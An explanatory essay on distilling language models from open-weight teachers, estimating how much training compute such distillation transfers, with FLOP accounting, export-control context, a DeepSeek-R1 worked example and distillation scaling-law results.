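# Distillation from open-weight models as a transfer of training compute

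## Background: open weights, teachers and the compute in a trained model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. When a developer publishes a large model, other people can use it as a teacher for their own models. Large models take an enormous amount of computation to train, so anyone who downloads one gets the product of that computation, and distillation may transfer it to other models.

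The timeline of main releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 came out around the turn of 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Lambert uses "open source" only for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, which excludes these models. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on the developer's servers, and customers use them through an API, an interface that receives requests and returns text.

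A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as capturing what the model has learned. Training finds good values for all of them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

### How developers train a language model, and what it costs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software uses these to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

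Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computation. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently and has absorbed much knowledge but is an unreliable assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of example responses, so that the model answers like the examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The grader can be a second model that predicts human preferences or a program that checks a mathematical answer. Today's reasoning models, which write out long step-by-step working (the reasoning trace) before they answer, owe much of their skill to this stage.

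The stages after pretraining overlap. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on post-training, describes many rounds of feedback and optimisation in which text from other models is now used at every step. Those models write prompts, produce example responses, judge which of two answers is better, and check answers for RL. A teacher can be used at any of these steps, though SFT is the simplest.

Developers and regulators measure training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Chip-hours depend on the chip and dollars on the market, while the number of operations follows from the size of the model and the amount of text. *CWM* (2025), a Meta paper on a code-writing model, derives the usual rule. To process one token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a sum. That makes two operations per weight, or 2N for a model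 with N parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the error would change if each number changed. It does this both for the weights and for the inputs to each layer, so it costs about twice as much as the forward pass, another 4N. With D tokens of training text, then:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Generation needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × N floating-point operations per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used the same approximation.

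Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each token it then generates takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. OpenThoughts 3, a public dataset from 2025 for teaching reasoning, holds roughly 10 billion tokens by Lambert's count. A teacher of this size would use 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to generate that many tokens, which is one three-thousandth of the compute used to train it. Developers discard many of the samples they generate, so the actual figure is higher, but the gap is large, and this is why distillation attracts interest as a source of compute.

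The rule has two known limitations. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should then count only those. The rule also leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, this hardly matters while the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's internal width. For a model 8,192 numbers wide, that is about 98,000 tokens. Ordinary answers are far shorter, but very long reasoning traces can get close enough for the rule to underestimate their compute.

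### Embodied compute

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the premise as being that scaling up training remains the key input to better models. With fewer chips, a country's developers can perform fewer FLOP in a year, so they train smaller models, use less text, or make fewer attempts. Developers who download published weights avoid this limit because the training has already been done on somebody else's chips. They need only enough hardware to run the model, which takes far less compute than training one from scratch, as *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) points out. A model's embodied compute is the computation spent on training it, regarded as something its weights carry. On this view, publishing the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP model from the example above gives every recipient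 the result of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever chips the recipient is allowed to buy.

A US rule of January 2025 also used training compute as a proxy for a model's performance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but did not restrict open weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026), but the controls on chips remained. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case and presume denial for anything more advanced. Since November 2026, data centres abroad that rent computing to companies in China and several other countries have also had to identify their end users, according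 to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

Open weights flow out of China as well as into it. Woodward and Rogoyski write that US companies such as Meta pioneered open releases, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead them. The chip shortage may be part of the reason. Chan, interviewed by Scientific American, argues that a company without the hardware to serve every user can still gain influence if others host its model, but adds that the restrictions do not fully explain the strategy. Developers in the United States therefore also benefit from compute that Chinese companies used.

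The term "embodied compute" can mislead, because nobody who downloads the example model can recover its 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and use them to train something different. The download contains one particular set of abilities, which came from one developer's choices of data and method. Another developer could have used the same FLOP to train on worse text and produced a worse model. Distillation is the main way for a recipient to transfer those abilities to a different model.

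### The two senses of distillation

The technical sense of "distillation" goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They thought researchers had been held back by equating a network's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how a network with a different architecture could hold the same knowledge. They proposed treating this knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a second network can imitate.

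A good deal of that mapping lies in the answers the teacher considers wrong. An image classifier shown a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still one many times larger than it gives "carrot". An ordinary label, which reads "BMW" and nothing else, contains none of this. So Hinton and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. To make the small probabilities count, they computed each one from the logits z as

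qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where a higher "temperature" T flattens the distribution. The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to T = 1 for use. Because soft targets contain more information per example, the student can often learn from much less data than the teacher needed.

They tried this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number, the student's built-in bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. In speech recognition, they averaged ten separately trained models, which raised accuracy on short slices of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%. They then distilled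 the ten into a single model of the original size, which kept most of that gain, reaching 60.8%. These were small networks on narrow tasks, so we can infer little from the percentages about language models with billions of parameters. But the results show that a teacher's outputs can carry knowledge that is absent from the student's own data.

For a language model, the same method applies at every token. If q is the teacher's probability for each possible next token k and p is the student's, training minimises −Σ q(k) log p(k), summed over all positions in the text. Another version takes fewer resources and trains the student on a response written by the teacher, as if a person had written it. The loss at each position is then −log p for the one token the teacher chose. This is SFT on the teacher's text, which is distillation in the loose sense. Lambert summarises current usage of the term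 as training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs.

The loose sense has prevailed for practical reasons. Matching a teacher's probabilities requires access to them, and closed services do not expose enough, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in Interconnects, a newsletter that Lambert also writes. It also normally requires teacher and student to share a tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens, because otherwise the two sets of probabilities refer to different tokens. Training on text avoids both problems, and a developer can filter the text, rewrite it, mix several teachers' work and add it to an existing training pipeline. It is also cheap. According to Lambert's lecture, one human judgement between two answers costs $1 to $10 or more, and the same judgement from a model costs less than a cent. Lambert thinks model-written text has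 largely replaced human writing for example responses.

Distillation is a vague concept. *The distillation panic*, Lambert's essay on Interconnects, describes a chain in which a developer uses a GPT model to write data for a small document-reading model, uses the small model to produce a much larger dataset, and trains a third model on that. It isn't obvious whether the third model is distilled from GPT. Lambert has a stake in the question, since he helped build the Olmo open models, which learned from both open and closed teachers, and his essay argues against hasty regulation of the technique. But the ambiguity is real, and it means that any count of transferred compute depends partly on how distillation is defined.

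Matching probabilities has returned with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. A student trained only on the teacher's writing gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so one odd token can lead to another. Lambert explains that in the theory of imitation learning, such errors can grow with the square of the output's length, but only in proportion to the length when the teacher corrects the student's own attempts. Lambert offers this as an analogy for language models, not as a theorem about them. On-policy distillation is now popular among leading developers, mostly within a single company's model family, where the tokenizers match.

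### What a downloaded teacher offers

Many distillers use closed models, but open weights allow several things that a closed service usually does not, starting with access to the full reasoning trace. Once models began to reason at length, the trace became the most valuable text to copy, and closed services stopped returning it. Google's Gemini quickly went from showing traces to hiding them, probably out of fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using trickery to extract hidden traces. Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can see every token it writes, which Lambert gives as one reason distillers turned to open models more often.

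Anyone with the weights can also compute the teacher's logits. This lets people outside the company that made the teacher do distillation in the technical sense, including on-policy distillation, as long as they can handle any mismatch between the teacher's and student's tokenizers.

Open weights also remove the provider's limits on how much output a developer can collect from a teacher. Closed services charge by the token, limit the rate of requests, watch for unusual activity and generally forbid customers to use the output to build competing models. In a statement quoted by Interconnects, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale and reported more than 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A developer who downloads the weights needs no account and is limited only by hardware. That limit is severe for the largest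 models. Kimi K3's parameters alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than any single chip holds.

A closed service generates its answers on the provider's chips, an advantage that discussions of embodied compute tend to overlook. Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" because a laboratory short of chips can buy generated text by the token instead of running its own cluster. A downloaded teacher provides the benefit of past training, but the recipient has to supply the compute to generate new answers. Other companies host open models for a fee, which reduces this difference, though generation still requires compute beyond what went into training the weights.

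A recipient of the weights can also change the teacher by training it further on a speciality before using it to teach, combining it with other models, or compressing it so that it costs less to run. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists such changes as reasons for caution, since the developer need not cooperate or even know about them. Licences attach conditions to some of these changes.

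Finally, nobody can take back a downloaded copy. The host of a closed model can revoke access or discontinue the model, sometimes abruptly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. In November The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the US government and American AI companies as clamping down together on the methods Chinese developers had relied on. For a developer in that position, a teacher it has already downloaded is worth more than a somewhat better one behind an API.

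A recipient who only runs a downloaded model gets its abilities as they are, at 2N FLOP per token. A recipient who uses it as a teacher can put part of those abilities into other models, such as a small one that takes less compute to run or one that already has strengths the teacher lacks. If the student is just a weaker copy, the gain over running the teacher is mostly the compute saved in running it. But a student can also surpass its teacher. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, largely because of distillation from Opus inside the company. The same essay notes that RL runs mainly on text the student generates itself, which no teacher can supply, so a recipient still needs its own chips to train the best models. This raises the question of whether teaching adds to the compute that a release has already transferred and,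 if so, whether it adds a fixed amount or more with every student trained.

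## How to count the compute a teacher passes on

Any estimate of the compute that passes from a teacher to a student involves four quantities, and they can differ a thousandfold:

- The teacher's embodied compute is what its developer spent on training it.
- The recipient's bill is what the recipient spends on generating the teacher's outputs and training the student on them.
- The replacement compute is what the recipient would have needed to make an equally good model without the teacher.
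- The saving is the replacement compute minus the bill.

The teacher in the earlier example was trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and needs 2 × 10²¹ to generate 10 billion tokens. Training a 10-billion-parameter student on those tokens for two epochs (two passes through the data) takes the recipient another 1.2 × 10²¹, for a total of 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training the teacher took almost 1,900 times as much, but calling this ratio a multiplier would wrongly suggest that each FLOP the recipient used had turned into 1,900.

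The recipient's gain depends on what it would have done without the teacher, so the ratio of the teacher's training compute to the student's is not a compute multiplier. If the teacher's developer had carelessly used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to get the same model, the ratio would be twice as high and the student would be no better. If the recipient could have trained an equally good student through RL with 2 × 10²² FLOP, it saved about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of the teacher's embodied compute. The student took about a sixth of the compute it would have needed without the teacher, so the multiplier, if there is one, is about six.

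Embodied compute also leaves out most of the compute used to develop a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A recipient without a teacher would have to run some of those experiments too, so they belong in the replacement compute. But many experiments only establish which methods work, and a recipient can often learn that from a paper. The recipient would get that part of the saving from the published method even if the weights stayed private.

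### The recipient's bill

Suppose the teacher has Nₜ parameters and the student Nₛ, and the student reads D tokens of the teacher's text E times. The rules for generation and training then give:

bill ≈ 2 × Nₜ × D + 6 × Nₛ × D × E

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) splits the compute in the same way and describes the student's training as a relatively small part of it. By the formula, that is true only if the teacher has more than 3E times as many parameters as the student. The formula underestimates the teacher's part, however, because it leaves out discarded samples and assumes that chips are as efficient at generating text as at training.

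Preparing the training data can take far more compute than training a student. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), a teacher answered 345,383 questions in about 348 hours of H100 time (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip). Two other models then shortened the correct traces, which took another 76 hours. All 55 student training runs together took 281 hours, or about five hours each. Someone who wanted only one of those students would have used well over 90% of the total H100 time before training began.

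Katherine Lambert (not the Lambert who writes Interconnects) and Luccioni measured electricity instead in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), using a teacher with 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a student with one billion parameters took 7.0 kilowatt-hours on an existing dataset and 16.65 when the teacher first had to write the answers. For a student with 13 billion parameters, it took 34.6 and 40.7. The teacher's electricity use is close to fixed, so it makes up a larger share of the total for small students.

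Headline figures often cover only the final training run. Quanta Magazine reports that a Berkeley lab trained a reasoning model, Sky-T1, for less than $450. That sum cannot include the cost of pretraining the teacher or the model the lab started from. By contrast, Interconnects reports that the developers of Olmo 3 used millions of GPU hours to produce synthetic data. That is a lot of compute, though it is small compared with the largest pretraining runs.

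### Replacement compute, and savings below zero

Nobody can observe replacement compute directly, because it belongs to a model that the recipient didn't train. The closest published measure is the compute-equivalent gain, from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C before and after an improvement, then estimate the compute C′ that an unimproved model would need to match the improved one. The gain is C′/C.

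One of their cases is Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft fine-tuned on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They put the gain at about 10 on a range of benchmarks and the fine-tuning compute at about 2.5% of the original training compute, C. A developer without the teachers would therefore have needed about 10C. The base model already accounted for C of that, so using the teachers saved roughly 9C, minus the fine-tuning compute. The calculation doesn't include GPT-4's training compute, which the same paper puts at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

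Davidson and colleagues warn against treating such a number as a measure of general improvement. More pretraining improves a model at nearly everything, while most of the techniques they studied help in particular domains. On mathematics tests, a student may match a model trained with ten times as much compute, yet be no better than before at recalling facts. Replacement compute is therefore of little use unless the relevant tests are specified. The method also assumes that the alternative to a teacher is more pretraining. For reasoning, the alternative is often RL, which may need much less compute, and replacement compute should be based on whichever effective alternative needs the least.

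Distillation can also take more compute than ordinary training. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a small student learned from each of three teachers in turn, and the compute total included the teacher's forward passes. In two of the three cases, ordinary training reached the same performance with fewer FLOP, though it needed more data. In Lambert and Luccioni's experiment, the 13-billion-parameter student averaged 99% of the teacher's scores after ordinary fine-tuning but only 85% after training on the teacher's text. The second method also used more energy.

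But for mathematics, at least, the baseline in that comparison was also distillation from a stronger teacher. One of the existing datasets they used, OpenR1-Math-220k, consists of solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, and someone else had already spent the compute to generate them. This suggests that a recipient should check what others have published before generating anything, and that a baseline "without the teacher" usually still relies on some other teacher.

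### A worked example: DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek made R1 by applying RL to V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. It then fine-tuned six smaller models on the data it had assembled for R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the size of that dataset:

| Domain | Samples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
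| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

Multiplying the number of samples by their average length gives 4.3 billion tokens, 92% of them mathematics and code. The paper also reports that the students trained on the data for two to three epochs, and lists the hours DeepSeek ran on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. That list omits pretraining, which Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* calculates from DeepSeek's earlier report on V3. The table below compares these figures with those for the student based on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

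| Step | H800 hours | FLOP (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3-Base | 2,660,000 (Epoch AI) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| RL for R1-Zero, the first reasoning model | 101,000 (*DeepSeek-R1*) | about 6 × 10²¹ |
| Training R1 | 41,000 (*DeepSeek-R1*) | not calculated |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 (*DeepSeek-R1*) | at least 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Fine-tuning the 32B student | 1,200–1,700 (calculated) | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ |
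| Pretraining the student's base | 2,400,000 (calculated) | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |

The calculated entries come from the 6ND and 2N rules, except for the RL entry, which is explained below. DeepSeek did not publish them. The hours assume that the chips reach 40% of the H800's peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for this kind of work, which would raise the student's fine-tuning to between 1,300 and 4,600 hours.

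At 40%, the total is between 6,200 and 6,700 H800 hours. The teacher took about 2.8 million, or about 430 times as many. In FLOP, using Epoch AI's later figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, the ratio is between 1,400 and 2,000.

This ratio is much lower after accounting for the pretraining of the student's base model. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes a pretraining dataset of 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter model saw all of it, its pretraining took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as all of the teacher's training. The figure for R1 comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which probably still includes an old overestimate of the RL. If so, the two totals are even closer. The student had already learned languages, facts and a good deal of mathematics before it was trained on R1's traces. The traces added a way of reasoning at length, so it makes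 more sense to compare the hours spent on distillation with the 142,000 hours that DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero and R1, which lowers the ratio from about 430 to about 22.

Even the figure of 22 rests on the wrong comparison, because some of the 41,000 hours went into training that did not benefit the students. The roughly 600,000 reasoning samples came from a checkpoint after R1's first stage of RL, not from the finished model, and the other 200,000 came from the process that DeepSeek had used for V3. The student also scored lower than its teacher on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, with 72.6% against 79.8%.

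A developer that wanted a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model would have applied RL to a model of that size directly, not to one with 671 billion parameters. The two need similar numbers of FLOP per token, but the larger one takes up about twenty times as much memory, so it has to run across many more chips and loses time to communication between them. DeepSeek ran RL on a model of the smaller size for more than 10,000 steps and got a much weaker model than the distilled one. If more RL could have closed the gap at all, the replacement compute must be higher than what that run used.

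The paper doesn't give the compute used for that run, but R1-Zero's training allows a rough estimate. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 responses each. Epoch AI inferred an average response length of about 4,000 tokens from a graph of the first 8,000 steps, and estimated 8 FLOP per active parameter per token. This gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or somewhat more because the responses grew longer near the end. (Epoch AI's total was a hundred times higher because it had to guess the number of responses per step before DeepSeek published it.) The training took 101,000 H800 hours, so the chips ran at about 2% of their peak. The same calculation for 10,000 steps on the 32-billion-parameter model gives 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take between 15,000 and 75,000 H800 hours at 2% to 10% utilisation.

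The saving was therefore probably at least 8,000 to 70,000 H800 hours, compared with 2.8 million for the teacher. This range is wide and depends on several assumptions, but it is a better answer than 430 or 2,000.

The result depends heavily on whether compute is counted in FLOP or chip-hours. R1-Zero's training took about three times as many FLOP as fine-tuning the student, but at least 58 times as many chip-hours, because RL spends most of its time generating text, which leaves much of a chip idle. There is a similar gap for creating the data. Generating the tokens that DeepSeek kept takes 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would be about 220 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, but creating the data took 5,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt and discarded the wrong ones, and generation again made poor use of the chips. Chip-hours are the better measure for a developer that cannot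 buy enough chips.

### Many students

Distillation doesn't use up the teacher's weights, no matter how many tokens they generate or how many recipients download them. The data can also be reused for many students. DeepSeek used its dataset for R1 and for six students with about 132 billion parameters in total. By the same calculation as above, fine-tuning all six takes 4,800 to 7,200 H800 hours. Making a separate dataset of the same kind for each would have added 25,000 hours.

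The compute that an open-weight teacher saves a single recipient grows with the number of students only until it equals the compute needed to train a substitute teacher. Suppose that, in some unit of compute, RL on one small model takes 40, distilling one takes 5, and training a substitute teacher takes 100. A recipient that wants one student would otherwise use 40 on RL, so the open-weight teacher saves it 35. A recipient that wants ten students would otherwise train its own teacher and distil from it, which takes 150, because running RL ten times would take 400. With the open-weight teacher it uses 50, so it saves 100. For twenty students it also saves 100.

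Savings add up across recipients that would each have trained their own teacher. Fifty such recipients could save 5,000 units in total, far more than anyone spent on the original. If one of them would have trained a teacher and published it for the rest, the release saved only 100 units in all. Many recipients would have trained nothing, because they had neither the chips nor the money. They gain abilities they could not otherwise have had, which may matter more than any saving, but adding compute they never had to the total is misleading.

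The 100 units in the example are the compute needed to replace the teacher. A recipient already saves that compute by downloading the model and running it, so an estimate that includes this saving cannot count it again when the recipient also distills from the model. Distillation adds to the saving only where the teacher itself would be unsuitable, for example because it is too large for the recipient's hardware.

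### Chains and double counting

Few students have learned, directly or indirectly, from only one model. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* says Alibaba's developers used Qwen2-72B-Instruct and a mathematical version of it to generate part of Qwen2.5's pretraining data, and used related models to filter the text. The R1 student described above was therefore built on a model that had already learned from other models. R1 itself also learned from other models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data in the pretraining of V3-Base, R1's base model, but found that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

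Adding up the compute of all these ancestors gives absurd totals. R1 contributes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Qwen2.5-32B 3.5 × 10²⁴. Qwen2-72B adds another 3 × 10²⁴ if it saw all 7 trillion tokens of its generation's dataset. The student would be credited with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although distillation from its last teacher took only a few thousand chip-hours. R1's compute would also be counted again for each of the student's siblings, so the six models together would include 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from R1, six times what DeepSeek used to train it.

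Two models can even contribute to each other's training. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that DeepSeek made V3 partly by distilling R1, yet the widely quoted figure of $6 million for V3 leaves out R1's training. R1, in turn, starts from V3-Base and reuses some of V3's fine-tuning data. If each model's total must include the other's, the sum never ends.

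Counting training runs instead of models avoids counting the same compute twice. V3-Base's pretraining happened once, and so did each later run, however many models they produced. Denain and Wu do this when a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version. The rule also works for students with several teachers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes developers who train separate experts with RL and distil them into one model. If the experts share a base, the total is the base's pretraining, counted once, plus each expert's RL.

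Counting runs gives the total compute behind a model, but it doesn't divide the credit for a saving among the models in a chain. Economists solve a similar problem with flour and bread by counting only the value that each stage adds. The equivalent for a chain of models is how much more compute the final developer would have needed if one model had been missing. Nobody outside Alibaba can determine this for Qwen2.5's synthetic data, because it would take a second pretraining run without that data.

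### Benefits outside the saving

A smaller student saves compute on every token it processes. R1 needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token and its 7-billion-parameter student about 1.4 × 10¹⁰. If users accept its weaker answers, the student saves as much compute as its fine-tuning used after 6 to 9 billion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter student needs only about 14% fewer FLOP per token than R1, so its main advantage is that it fits on far fewer chips. These advantages don't belong in a count of training compute, though for a company with many users they may be worth more than the training.

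Tailoring is harder to express in FLOP. DeepSeek built its two smallest students on math versions of Qwen2.5, so R1's traces could build on an existing speciality. A recipient can also choose prompts so that it generates traces only in its own field. The replacement compute for such a narrow student may be low if a short RL run would have produced the same result.

Finally, a student can be the starting point for more training. DeepSeek did no RL on its students and left that to others, though it expected RL to improve them substantially. Epoch AI explains that RL works much better on models that are already good, because more of their early attempts earn a reward. A distilled student might therefore improve more per FLOP of later RL. If so, the benefit of the teacher would grow with the compute the recipient uses for RL, whereas the compute saved in producing the student is fixed.

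## Scaling-law experiments: when an existing teacher saves compute

Researchers can estimate replacement compute by training many students both with and without a teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, mostly at Apple, did this for pretraining. Their teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens from the English part of C4, a public collection of web text. They used these runs to derive a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and amount of training.

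Unlike DeepSeek's students, theirs did not learn from text written by the teacher but matched its probabilities on ordinary web text.

### The loss and the fitted law

Leaving out a small term that keeps training stable, the student minimises a weighted sum at each position:

loss = (1 − λ) × [−log p(x)] + λ × [−Σ q(k) log p(k)]

Here x is the token that actually comes next, and p and q are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, as before. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary pretraining. Busbridge and colleagues set it to 1, so their students learned only from the teacher. They left the temperature at 1 because much higher or lower values made the students worse. Hinton and colleagues' image classifiers needed a higher temperature, but ordinary text usually has several plausible continuations, so a language model's probabilities are informative without raising the temperature.

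The law predicts cross-entropy, the average of −log p(x) on text the model has not seen. Lower is better. For models trained without a teacher, with N parameters and D tokens, the fitted law is:

L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

E is about 1.22. No model can get below it, because text is not fully predictable. The rest shrinks as the model and its training data grow. For a distilled student with Nₛ parameters and Dₛ tokens, the law is:

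Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A′ / Nₛ^α′ + B′ / Dₛ^β′)^γ′

- Lₜ is the teacher's own cross-entropy, which a student of unlimited size and training would reach.
- Lₜ^(−c₀) grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.
- The square bracket compares the teacher with L₀, the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. It is close to 1 when the teacher is much better than that and falls towards 0 as the teacher gets worse.
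- The last bracket has the same form as in the ordinary law and shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer.

A better teacher lowers the first term and raises the rest, so each student has a best teacher, and a stronger one makes the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues fitted the law to 697 distillation runs, and its predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

The law includes the teacher's loss but not its size, so a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produce equally good students if their losses are equal. The small one takes much less compute to run, so a recipient choosing among open models should prefer it.

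### What a recipient of open weights pays

With the usual approximation of 2N operations per token for a forward pass, the cost formula is:

compute ≈ 6 × Nₛ × Dₛ + 2 × Nₜ × Dₛ + 6 × Nₜ × Dₜ

The terms cover training the student, computing the teacher's logits and training the teacher on Dₜ tokens. Busbridge and colleagues include or leave out each of the last two, which gives four scenarios.

| Scenario | Teacher's logits | Teacher's training | Who is in this position |
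|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | free | free | A recipient of published logits |
| Teacher inference | paid | free | A recipient of open weights |
| Teacher pretraining | free | paid | A developer that trains a teacher and reuses its stored logits for many students |
| Teacher pretraining and inference | paid | paid | A developer that trains a teacher for one student |

Developers who use an open-weight teacher don't have to train it, but they still have to compute its logits. In pretraining, the teacher has to process all the text the student trains on. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. If the teacher uses 37 billion parameters per token, as R1 does, computing its logits for the same text takes another 7.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 60% of the total. Distilling R1's reasoning took far less compute because the dataset had only 4.3 billion tokens.

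A developer could publish the logits too, but Busbridge and colleagues calculate that a full set for all of C4, about 2 trillion tokens, would take up 260 petabytes. Keeping only the 128 largest probabilities at each position raised the student's loss by 0.11, but the loss was as good as with the full set when they also gave the real next token some weight (λ = 0.7). At four bytes per entry, storing 128 entries per position for 1 trillion tokens would take about half a petabyte.

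Truncation also helps recipients who compute logits during training. *CSD* (2026) describes a method for distilling between models with different tokenizers, a mismatch that would otherwise rule out many open teachers. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, keeping 128 logits cut the time per training step from 7.45 to 3.66 seconds and lowered the average score by only 0.25 points. Moving logits between chips also adds overhead that a FLOP count doesn't include. According to *Accelerating Compound LLM Training Workloads with Maestro* (2026), the logits of a Qwen3.5 model take up 62.5 times as much space as the internal state the model computes them from.

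Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Distilled Pretraining* that the compute used to produce the teacher's logits should not count towards distillation at all, because developers now save logits while training the teacher, and cheap GPUs without fast connections can compute the rest. Saved logits help outsiders only if the developer publishes them. The point about cheap GPUs matters more to a recipient that cannot buy advanced chips, but it depends on the teacher's size. Their teacher had 8 billion parameters and fits on one GPU, whereas Kimi K3 is too large for any single chip.

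### Where the saving runs out

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation from an existing teacher beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. A teacher changes how quickly a student learns, but not what a network of that size can represent. With the best possible teacher, both methods eventually reach the same loss. With any other teacher, the distilled student ends up worse.

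The table below applies the two fitted laws to the 8-billion-parameter student. It assumes a teacher with a loss of 1.7, the loss that the ordinary law gives for a model with 37 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Tokens used in distillation | Tokens for the same loss without a teacher | FLOP with free logits | FLOP including logits | FLOP without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
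| 100 billion | about 300 billion | 0.5 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²² |
| 1 trillion | about 1.7 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | 12.2 × 10²² | 8 × 10²² |

The recipient of open weights saves about 14% of the compute in the shorter run, but would use 50% more compute than ordinary training in the longer one. Published logits would save the recipient 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, about 1% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3-Base. At 10 trillion tokens, the two predicted losses are almost identical.

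These figures are extrapolations, because the fit covers students with losses above 2.3 and the students in the table have losses of 1.9 to 2. A 1% error in the predicted loss would be as large as the advantage at 1 trillion tokens, so the second row is a rough guide at best.

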